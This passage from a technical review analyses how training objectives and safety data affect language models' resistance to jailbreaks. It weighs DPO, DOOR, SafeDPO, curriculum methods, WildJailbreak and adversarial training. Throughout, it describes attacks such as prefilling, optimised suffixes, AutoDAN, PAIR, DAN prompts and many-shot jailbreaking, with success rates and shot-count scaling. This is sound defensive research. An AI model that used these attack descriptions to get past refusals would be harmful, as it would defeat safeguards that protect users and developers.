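| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
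| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

These figures do not support the conclusion well. On the last three datasets, all the intervals overlap, and the best and worst objectives differ by at most 1.6 points. On mathematics, ORPO did best, but SFT came second and KL-regularised tuning came last. If the errors are independent, ORPO's advantage over SFT is about 2.1 standard errors, while the KL penalty's disadvantage is about 2.9. The averages are therefore stronger evidence of harm from the KL penalty than of benefit from ORPO. Yet Vennemeyer and colleagues describe SFT and DPO as consistently more vulnerable and credit the KL penalty with limiting the damage.

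An average over training lengths could hide a difference that appears late, and their claim rests on the longest runs. In those runs, the ASR rose most steeply for SFT and DPO on mathematics, and results from the five models began to group by objective instead of by model. But they report no repeat runs with different random seeds, so chance could explain part of a gap that appears only in the longest runs. After 800,000 tokens, the ASR was nearly the same for ORPO (8.7%) and inoculation prompting (9.3%). The ORPO model also solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems, against 73.5% for inoculation prompting, so it may have kept more of its refusals partly because it had learned less.

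The KL result says little about whether the KL penalty in RLHF causes jailbreaks. In RLHF the reference model has usually had less safety training than the final model, so the penalty can pull against refusals. Here the reference model was the finished chat model, so the penalty should have protected them. It was also weak. With the coefficient of 0.001 that they used, a divergence of 10 would change the loss by only 0.01. (The formula they print subtracts the penalty from a loss that training minimises, which would reward drift, but that is probably a misprint.)

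The data also differed between objectives, and only SFT and KL-regularised tuning used identical text. For DPO and ORPO, Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe responses among the rejected answers, and the SFT model never trained on those responses. Conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting changed the prompts.

### Separate terms for refusing and unlearning

Zhao and colleagues studied losses for teaching refusals, which is closer to the question of why safety training leaves models open to jailbreaks. Their complaint about DPO, as described earlier, is that it nearly stops learning once the margin is wide and can let the refusal itself become less likely. Their replacement, DOOR (dual-objective optimisation for refusal), gives each aim its own term:

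$$L_{\text{DOOR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,y_{l,<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

As before, $y_w$ is the refusal, $y_l$ the harmful answer, and $s_\theta$ the log ratio between the trained and reference models. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on a refusal that follows the first few tokens of a harmful answer, much like the recovery examples of Qi's group. This term keeps raising the refusal's probability however wide the margin becomes.

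The second term, known as negative preference optimisation, makes the harmful answer less likely. Its gradient carries the weight $2\sigma(\beta s_\theta(x,y_l))$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.5$, the weight is down to 0.013 once the answer's log probability has dropped by 10. Zhao and colleagues also tried plain gradient ascent, which lacks this shrinking weight, and the model's scores on general knowledge and common sense fell substantially. The form of a penalty can therefore have a large effect, though in this case the effect was on general ability.

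A further version, W-DOOR, is meant to concentrate learning on words that turn an answer into a refusal, such as "cannot". It multiplies the loss on each refusal token by $\rho_t^{1/\tau}$, where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under a model already trained with DPO, divided by its probability under the reference model. A larger $\tau$ makes the weights more even. With $\tau=5$, a token the DPO model makes ten times more likely gets a weight of 1.58, and one it makes ten times less likely gets 0.63.

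The safety data consisted of 400 pairs of refusals and harmful answers, and the researchers mixed in 400 ordinary instructions. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Multi-turn | Prefilling | Optimised suffixes | AutoDAN | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 52.1% | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 40.9% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 51.1% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 39.6% |
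| DPO | 52.1% | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 48.9% | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 44.7% | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.0% |

SFT with harmful openings uses no new kind of loss, yet it accounts for 47.6 of the 51.3 points of improvement under prefilling and about three-quarters of the improvement under optimised suffixes. In separate tests, adding harmful openings to the data made every method more resistant to prefilling, though DPO gained less than the SFT-based methods.

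The SFT and DOOR rows differ by the unlearning term, which lowered the ASR by 1.6 points under prefilling, 5.0 under optimised suffixes and 4.1 under AutoDAN. Its effect on multi-turn attacks was 2.2 points, or two conversations out of 94. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, it again lowered the ASR by 5.0 points under suffixes but raised it by 2.0 under multi-turn attacks. Token weighting helped against prefilling and multi-turn attacks but not against suffixes, and it raised over-refusal by 3.3 points. Changing $\tau$, or replacing the exponential weight with a bounded one, made little difference.

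DPO did much worse than SFT under prefilling attacks but about equally well under suffix attacks and AutoDAN. This suggests that DPO's defect is narrower than the general criticism of it implies. The table doesn't show whether the DPO model's training data included harmful openings. If it didn't, the missing data could explain part of the gap.

Two features of the experiment make small differences hard to interpret. The researchers optimised the suffix and AutoDAN attacks against the original model and reused them on the trained models, so these attacks were not tailored to the trained models' weaknesses. The models that resisted prefilling best had also moved furthest from the original, which may account for some of their advantage.

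### When a wider margin moves both answers the same way

Zhao and colleagues found that, after a harmful opening, their DPO model gave refusal tokens an even lower probability than the original model did. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) propose that this kind of failure results from what they call gradient entanglement.

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, the direction in which the parameters would move to make the preferred answer more likely, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. To first order, the change in each log probability is the product of its own gradient with that step:

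$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive and depends on the step size and the current margin. Each answer's change includes the product $g_w\cdot g_l$, which is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. Some invented values, with $C=1$, show what can happen:

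| $\|g_w\|$ | $\|g_l\|$ | $g_w\cdot g_l$ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | −3.4 | +3.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | +2.4 | +0.6 | +1.8 |

In every row the margin widens, so the DPO loss improves. But in the second row the refusal becomes less likely, and in the third the harmful answer becomes more likely.

Adding an SFT term for the preferred answer, as ORPO does, gives $g_w$ more weight in the step. In the second row, doubling that weight gives +0.4 for the refusal and −0.8 for the harmful answer, which is what a developer wants. Tripling it gives +1.4 and +0.8, so training makes the harmful answer more likely too. The right weight depends on the gradients, which vary from pair to pair.

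Yuan and colleagues tested this on summarisation with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected summary, while losses with an extra term for the preferred summary raised its probability. They also trained the small model GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages. The correct answer became more likely when the two answers were the single words "positive" and "negative", but less likely when the same words followed the label in both answers. The drop grew with the number of shared words.

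None of these tests involved refusals or jailbreaks. A refusal and a harmful answer usually share few words and often diverge at the first token, so their gradients should conflict less than those of two similar summaries. Entanglement is a plausible reason for the weak refusals that Zhao's group saw under DPO, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

### Safety as a constraint

A more drastic change to the objective is to forbid unsafe responses outright. The KL-penalised optimum gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce, whereas a hard constraint gives unsafe responses none. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a constraint by setting the reward of any unsafe response to minus infinity. Its data have a helpfulness preference label for each pair of responses and a separate safety label for each response.

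Under the new reward, a safe answer must always score higher than an unsafe one. The method therefore keeps a pair if its preferred answer is safe, swaps the two answers if only the rejected one is safe, and discards the pair if neither is. The paper proves that ordinary DPO on the edited pairs has the same loss as the constrained problem, so the new objective is equivalent to an edit of the dataset.

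They also add a margin $\Delta$, which demands a wider gap whenever a safe answer is compared with an unsafe one:

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]-\Delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[y_w\text{ safe},\,y_l\text{ unsafe}]\Big)$$

The researchers tested the models on 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal:

| Training | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Over-refusal |
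|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Kim and colleagues take the second row as evidence that filtering the data is not enough and that safety has to be built into the objective. Their other results suggest that most of the gain in safety came from the edited labels. With $\Delta=0$, SafeDPO's loss is identical to DPO's, yet it already produced a high share of harmless responses on their main test set. Adding SafeDPO's margin to ordinary DPO, without editing the pairs, did not make it nearly as safe. In the table, too, changing only the labels under standard DPO raised the share of harmless responses from 14.5% to 81.5%. However, the unsafe prompts were plain requests, so these figures do not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

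*Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps reinforcement learning and changes how it enforces the constraint. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, maximises reward subject to a limit $d$ on average harmfulness, and adjusts the weight on that limit throughout training. The newer method fixes the weight at $\lambda$ and applies it only when the average exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta)-\lambda\max\{J_C(\theta),\,0\}$$

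$J_R$ is the average reward, and $J_C$ is the average harmfulness minus the limit $d$. At the optimum, average harmfulness exceeds $d$ by at most the gain in reward divided by the penalty weight $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a tighter guarantee.

The guarantee covers the average over training prompts, which makes it a weak defence against jailbreaks. If the limit is 1% and jailbreaks make up 1% of the prompts, a model could answer every jailbreak and still satisfy the constraint, as long as it gave no other harmful responses. In the paper's tests, human evaluators preferred the new method's responses in about 60% of comparisons, on both ordinary and jailbreak prompts. That figure cannot be converted into an ASR, and some of the gain may come from the new model for judging harm and its labelled data.

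### Preference-trained models under optimised suffixes

In a comparison of released models, the objective seems to matter much more. Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), compared models trained for safety with RLHF or DPO to models trained to refuse through fine-tuning alone. For each model, they searched for a string of characters to append to 25 harmful requests and measured how much it raised the attack success rate.

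After 100 steps of the search, the string had not raised the ASR at all on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling 7B, both trained on preferences, but had raised it by at least 40 points on the fine-tuned models. Some of the fine-tuned models had refused plain harmful requests nearly as reliably as the preference-trained ones. For example, a Llama 2 7B that the researchers trained to imitate the chat version's responses to ordinary users learned to refuse such requests but not to resist optimised strings.

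But the two groups differed in much more than the loss. They had different training data, and human testers had worked extensively on the safety of several of the preference-trained models. Meade and colleagues made only one comparison that held the dataset fixed, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's preference dataset once with SFT and once with DPO. The large gap between the groups disappeared in this comparison. The search broke both models equally fast and raised their ASRs by similar amounts. The researchers suggest that the model was too small, or the data insufficient, for DPO to work properly. That is possible, and one pair of small models cannot rule out a benefit at larger scale.

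### When the same dataset is not the same data

Even that pair did not train on quite the same text. SFT uses only the preferred answer in each comparison, whereas DPO also uses the rejected one, so DPO learns from twice as many answers in the same file. Replacing every rejected answer with gibberish would change the DPO loss but not the SFT loss.

In safety training, the additional answers are examples of what the model should not produce. In the study of benign fine-tuning, DPO and ORPO trained on them and SFT did not. DOOR trained on complete harmful answers, while its SFT baseline used only their openings. SafeDPO kept pairs that the filtered version of DPO discarded, and used the unsafe answers in them as rejected examples. If a contrastive loss does better in such a comparison, the reason could be either the loss or the harmful examples.

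A defender of the objective could reply that the ability to learn from bad examples is part of what makes a loss good. That is a fair point for a developer choosing a method, and the examples are easy to produce. Zhao's group made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model to give harmful answers. But the reply leaves open whether the original weakness came from the loss or from a lack of harmful answers in the training data.

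Two controls would help to separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. The first includes the harmful answers in the SFT data as openings from which the model has to recover. DOOR's SFT baseline comes close to this, and it removed most of the advantage under prefilling. The second keeps the DPO loss but replaces the harmful rejected answers with harmless ones, such as badly written refusals. Neither Vennemeyer et al. nor Zhao et al. report the second control.

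DPO often failed to beat SFT, even though the extra examples should favour the contrastive losses. It did no better in Vennemeyer's averages on mathematics, in Meade's controlled pair, or in Zhao's tests with AutoDAN. Harmful examples evidently don't help much by themselves, at least in the small amounts and with the loss used there.

### Identical refusals, different losses

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of rejected answers. It studies an unusual kind of model that passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times. Users can run fewer of these passes, or loops, to save computing. Ouro-1.4B gave real help with 7.9% of harmful requests when it ran its normal four loops, and with 23.6% when it ran two.

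The researchers fine-tuned this model to refuse, using the same examples, schedule and settings, and varied only where they applied the loss. The standard version applied it after the last loop. A second used a weighted mixture of all four loops, and a third picked one loop at random for each example.

| Loss | Harmful help, 1 loop | Over-refusal, 1 loop | Harmful help, 4 loops | Over-refusal, 4 loops |
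|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 27.0% | 40.0% | 7.9% | 15.0% |
| Last loop | 0.9% | 86.5% | 0.4% | 23.6% |
| Weighted mixture | 0.9% | 92.6% | 1.2% | 23.6% |
| Random loop | 0.8% | 58.5% | 1.5% | 17.6% |

All three losses nearly eliminated help with harmful requests, so attack success rate alone would have shown no difference between them, but they differed in over-refusal. With one loop, the models trained on the last loop or the mixture refused almost everything, while the model trained on random loops still distinguished some harmless requests from harmful ones.

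Azizi and colleagues repeated the last-loop and random-loop training with three random seeds. When running a single loop, the models trained with the random-loop loss refused harmful requests 37 to 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones, compared with 2 to 12 points for the last-loop loss. Because these ranges are far apart, they are better evidence for an effect of the objective than any of the comparisons with DPO. The effect also appeared in a second model, Huginn-0125, which normally runs up to 32 loops. After last-loop training, it gave harmful help 19.4% of the time when running four loops. After random-loop training, the rate was 4.0% or less at every depth.

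Changing the objective helped here because it extended the loss to conditions that the standard version had left out. Last-loop training never applies the loss to the model's state after one loop, just as ordinary refusal examples never include a half-finished harmful answer. Random-loop training covers that state without any new text. At four loops, where both versions had trained, over-refusal differed by only six points.

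The training used plain harmful requests, and the researchers then tested two kinds of jailbreak it had not included. In two trained versions, the highest rate of harmful help at any depth fell from 35.4% to 6.4% and 8.2% under refusal suppression, and from 72.1% to 15.5% and 23.3% when the prompt assigned a persona without morals. Refusals learned from plain requests therefore carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but the trained versions also refused more harmless requests. With the persona prompt at full depth, that refusal rate rose from 13.4% to 53.8% in one version and 37.6% in the other.

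## What changes when the objective stays fixed and the safety data vary

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes one of the largest experiments that keep the loss fixed and change the training examples. The researchers collected about 5,700 kinds of trick that ordinary users had tried on chatbots, then used language models to disguise harmful requests with them. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, contains plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, harmless requests that look dangerous, and harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

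The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, from which they had removed all refusals, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full mix had 50,000 examples of each of the four kinds. Every run used ordinary SFT. In the table, the first three columns of figures are ASRs and the last two are over-refusal rates:

| Safety data | Plain requests | Jailbreaks like those in training | DAN jailbreaks | Harmless, plain | Harmless, jailbreak style |
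|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak style, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
| Jailbreak style, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Both styles, harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
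| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Training on plain harmful requests nearly eliminated harmful answers to them, but jailbreaks still worked more than half the time. Adding jailbreaks to the training data cut their success rate to below 2% without changing the loss function. Models trained only on jailbreak-style prompts refused those prompts but answered 21% to 32% of plain harmful requests, which should have been easier to refuse if the models had learned to recognise harm.

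When the training data contained no harmless prompts in jailbreak style, the model refused more than half of such prompts, apparently because it treated the style itself as a sign of danger. Including them in training cut over-refusal to under 3% and raised the ASR by only 1.5 points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense repair may have caused so much over-refusal because they balanced their refusals with general conversations instead of harmless questions on similar topics.

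The harmless examples also helped the models refuse DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, a separate collection of user-written jailbreaks. Adding these examples to the harmful jailbreaks in the safety data lowered the attack success rate on DAN from 44.3% to 16.0%. A model that can't rely on style has to detect the harm itself, which should carry over better to other jailbreaks. However, the addition made no difference on a second outside collection of simpler jailbreaks.

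### Wrong labels and bare refusals

Another training mix in *WildTeaming at Scale* used the preferred responses from existing public safety data as the text to imitate. The ASR on plain requests was 66.0%, higher than with no safety data. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) found a likely reason in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, where they used a judge model to check two public preference datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because the annotators had marked the safer of two responses even when both were harmful. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which was part of the public mix, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. A developer who trains on such pairs can end up rewarding harmful answers and mistakenly blaming the loss.

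The content of the responses matters even when the labels are right. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) trained reasoning models on 1,000 examples each. Building the examples from successful jailbreaks instead of plain harmful requests lowered the average ASR by about 14 points, but those examples explained what made each prompt dangerous. Pairing the same jailbreaks with bare refusals lowered the average ASR only from 66.7% to 62.6%. WildJailbreak's refusals were detailed, and there were many times more of them.

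### The same pairs in a different order

Kumar and colleagues kept only the 10,931 of 92,840 pairs that had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. They used about 7,400 of these to train three models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters, starting from versions that had already lost their built-in refusals.

Their method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs from easy to hard. A pair is easy if the untrained model's response is closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training has three stages, one for each third of the pairs. Each stage draws from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows. After each stage, the current model becomes the reference model in the DPO loss.

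All the methods they compared used the same pairs, the same DPO formula and the same $\beta$. These are ASRs averaged over the three models, with plain harmful requests in the first column of figures:

| Method | Order of pairs | New reference models | Plain requests | Prefilling | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | No | 23.5% | 45.3% | 23.9% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | No | 19.3% | 40.8% | 18.9% |
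| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool | No | 13.9% | 33.2% | 14.6% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Yes | 19.1% | 34.9% | 19.4% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, growing pools | Yes | 9.9% | 22.6% | 8.8% |

The average attack success rate across five kinds of attack fell from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9% with Staged-Competence. Over-refusal stayed at about 1% or less, and scores on a general-knowledge test fell by one to three points.

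The sequential method is the only one that changes just the order, and it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by four or five points. On Qwen3 8B, it barely changed the ASR for prefilling attacks (60.0% against 59.3%). The larger gains came from methods that also changed something else.

The growing pool changes how often the model sees each pair. Let $d$ be a pair's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and let $u$ be the share of training completed. Ignoring a tiny starting pool, the pool at time $u$ holds the easiest $\sqrt{u}$ of the pairs. A pair joins at $u=d^2$, and its chance of being drawn is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{u}$. Relative to the average pair, the number of times it comes up is

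$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{du}{\sqrt{u}}=2(1-d)$$

The easiest pair appeared twice as often as average, and the hardest almost never appeared. The same examples therefore had very different weights, and some of the gain may come from training less on the hardest pairs.

Replacing the reference model between stages changes the objective. If every stage used the same reward $r$ and reached its KL-penalised optimum, three stages would multiply the original model's probabilities by $\exp(3r/\beta)$ instead of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the same as one stage with $\beta/3$. This is only a rough guide because the real stages use different pairs, but Staged-Competence does let the model move further from its starting point. The experiment can't show whether standard DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would have done as well.

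Kumar and colleagues also measured how far into a harmful answer the training had an effect. For each token $y_t$ of a harmful answer, they computed its suppression:

$$\delta(t)=\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Total suppression was about three times larger with Staged-Competence than with standard DPO. Over positions 20 to 100, mean suppression rose from 3.3 nats with standard DPO, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely, to 9.0 nats with Staged-Competence, which makes it about 8,100 times less likely.

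Even the figure for standard DPO, a 45% success rate for prefilling, is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO barely changes late tokens. Lyu and colleagues proved that result only for short or gentle training, and these runs lasted five epochs. Prefilling can still work after such training because making one particular harmful text less likely does not ensure a refusal, and the model can continue with different harmful words.

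After standard DPO, kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts drew harmful answers 29.7% of the time, and more common kinds did so 16.5% of the time. The rarest kind drew none, however, so frequency was not the only factor. Staged-Competence cut both rates by about three-quarters, to 7.5% and 4.4%. Kumar and colleagues stress that the drop was larger for the rare kinds, which is true in percentage points.

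### More examples

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, as few as 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference. It took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, to score above 95% on a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that 60 safety examples were enough for a robust defence when the model learned to state the intention behind a request before responding. The two studies used different responses and attacks, so there is no general figure for how many examples a developer needs.

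More data can also give worse results. Kumar and colleagues repeated their experiment with 45,175 pairs from another public dataset, BeaverTails, which they think had noisier labels. After standard DPO, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 72.2% of plain requests, compared with 22.2% after training on the smaller set. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 58.5% and 38.1%. The larger set had only 4,617 distinct prompts, which may also have made the results worse. They ran each combination only once.

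### Many-shot jailbreaking

The best-known test of whether more training can fix a weakness is by Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges, or shots, in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Against Claude 2.0, five shots did nothing and 256 worked consistently. The probability of a harmful answer followed a power law in the number of shots $n$:

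$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ shots})\big]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K$$

The left side shrinks as the harmful answer becomes more likely. When $K$ is zero, the logarithm of the right side is $\log C-\alpha\log n$, a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. $C$ sets where the line starts and $\alpha$ how steeply it falls. To bring the left side down to some level $L$, the attacker needs

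$$n=\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose $C/L$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so that the attack takes 100 shots. Training that doubles $C$ raises the number to 400, which an attacker with a long context window can still manage. Training that halves $\alpha$ instead raises it to 10,000. If $\alpha$ were zero, adding shots would not help the attacker.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning raised the starting point but did not reduce the slope. They then trained on the attack, pairing prompts of up to ten shots with harmless responses, and got the same result from both methods. In the reinforcement learning runs, using the attack in as many as half of the prompts made no qualitative difference. They suspect that the attack uses the same mechanism as in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which developers want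 to keep.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, which mixed many-shot attacks that end in an appropriate response with normal conversations. The table gives the slopes for attacks in which made-up labels mark the speakers. A negative slope means that each added shot makes the bad answer more likely:

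| Attack | Source of examples used in training? | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | Yes | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | No | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | No | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Insulting the user | Yes | −0.013 | +0.005 |

Fine-tuning removed the downward slope on three of the four sets, including both sets left out of the fine-tuning data. It nearly eliminated successful attacks at the longest lengths tested, and over-refusal fell.

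The two studies used different models, but the length of the training examples may explain much of the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48, so they never tested beyond the lengths in their data. Qi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with recovery examples, which protected best near the lengths the model had trained on. Neither of the first two studies tested the retrained models on hundreds of shots, where the original attack was strongest.

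### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can also add safety data before fine-tuning begins. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of a web corpus. All the models then had the same instruction tuning, which included WildJailbreak, and all had an ASR near zero on plain harmful requests. Differences appeared only after further fine-tuning on school mathematics:

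| Pretraining data | ASR after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest texts | 43.8% |
| Safest texts, plus harmful texts rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts of moral education | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text did slightly worse than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the refusal dialogues lowered the ASR by 8.5 points and adding moral education lowered it by 5.1, although they credit moral education with the largest gain. Because they added the parts one after another, the table doesn't show what each would do alone.

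When data enter training can also matter. In another version, Maini and colleagues inserted a special tag into harmful pretraining texts and, at generation time, discarded continuations that made the tag likely. The attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tag only during instruction tuning.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of data but varied when in pretraining they introduced them. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining often gave the safest models. A later start also means less safety data in total, although they point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. Under optimised suffixes, the only jailbreak they tested, timing made no noticeable difference unless the model also used the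 tag to filter its output. The clearest benefit of these data is that refusals survive later training, which is different from resisting a jailbreak.

How well refusals survive fine-tuning also depends on the fine-tuning data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning does more damage when its data resemble the original safety data. Low similarity reduced the harmfulness score by at most 10.33%, and usually by less. A developer therefore can't fully judge a safety dataset without knowing what customers will train the model on next.

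### Attacks missing from the training data

When the loss stays the same, training on new safety examples is very effective against attacks like those in the examples and usually gives some protection against other attacks. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) designed the dataset in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* to measure the protection against other attacks. They used DPO to train four Llama and Qwen models, of 7 to 72 billion parameters, on about 2,000 examples covering 11 styles of attack, then tested them on nine other styles and on different topics. The attack success rate fell by 10% to 30%, and after training the most successful of the new styles worked around 5% of the time.

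Some of the new styles were similar to those in the training data, which included two variants of one attack family while the test included a third. The attacks were also fixed templates, and nobody searched for new attacks that worked against the retrained models.

Training on plain examples alone protects less reliably against jailbreaks. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, it lowered the ASR of DAN prompts from 66.0% to 43.7%, but that of jailbreaks built from a wider range of tricks only from 71.0% to 57.5%. Wang and colleagues found no improvement on one of their models. Standard DPO on Kumar and colleagues' plain pairs did better, lowering the ASR of optimised suffixes on Llama 3 8B from 67.6% to 23.6%, but Kumar and colleagues had built those suffixes against the original chat model. When they ran three other attacks afresh against each trained model, Staged-Competence had a lower ASR than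 standard DPO every time, although on Llama 3 8B under PAIR the difference was within the variation between training runs.

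## Adversarial training, which changes both

Adversarial training searches for the inputs on which the current model does worst, trains the model on them, and then searches again. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

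Adversarial training uses the worst-case objective described earlier, where $T(x)$ is the set of alterations the search may try on each harmful request $x$. The inner search changes the data by producing inputs that the dataset did not contain. The outer loss changes the objective because it counts only the worst version of each request instead of averaging over versions.

Suppose a harmful request has ten possible wordings. Model A gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, whichever wording the user picks. Model B always refuses nine of the wordings and always answers the tenth. Taking the probability of a harmful answer as the loss gives:

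| | Average loss | Worst-case loss | Attacker who tries each wording once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65% |
| Model B | 0.1 | 1 | 100% |

The two models have the same average loss, but A does much better on the min-max objective. An attacker who can keep trying may still succeed against a model with a low worst-case loss.

If only one input maximizes the loss, the gradient of that maximum is the gradient of the loss at that input. Each training step is therefore an ordinary step on the example the search found, and an engineer who saved those examples could describe the whole run as data collection. Unlike with a fixed dataset, however, each update changes which input is worst. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment that trained on a fixed set of attack prompts and had negative results. Larger fixed collections such as WildJailbreak have since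 done much better, so updating the attacks during training is not always necessary.

### Searching for prompts

*HarmBench* introduced R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), the model that later answered nearly every past-tense request. Its training searches for strings of characters to append to harmful requests. One such search takes about 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, so Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 steps they drew eight from the pool, improved them with five rounds of search against the current model, and then updated the model. They also replaced a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep it varied. The loss for each attack prompt $\tilde{x}$ was

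$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})-\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $y$ is a fixed refusal and $\hat{y}$ is the harmful text that the search tries to make likely. An ordinary SFT loss on harmless conversations preserved the model's usefulness.

R2D2's ASR under optimised suffixes was 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Mazeika and colleagues found smaller gains against attacks unlike the one in training. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared R2D2 with Mistral's own chat model of the same size. Under optimised suffixes, R2D2's ASR was 7.8% and the Mistral model's was 88.7%, but under PAIR's rewritten prompts the figures were 59.9% and 69.5%. Prefilling still worked on R2D2 46.9% of the time. Some of the protection did carry over to human-written jailbreaks, where R2D2's ASR was 14.2% and the Mistral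 model's was 77.4%. The two models had different fine-tuning data, though, so the search for suffixes during training may not account for the whole gap.

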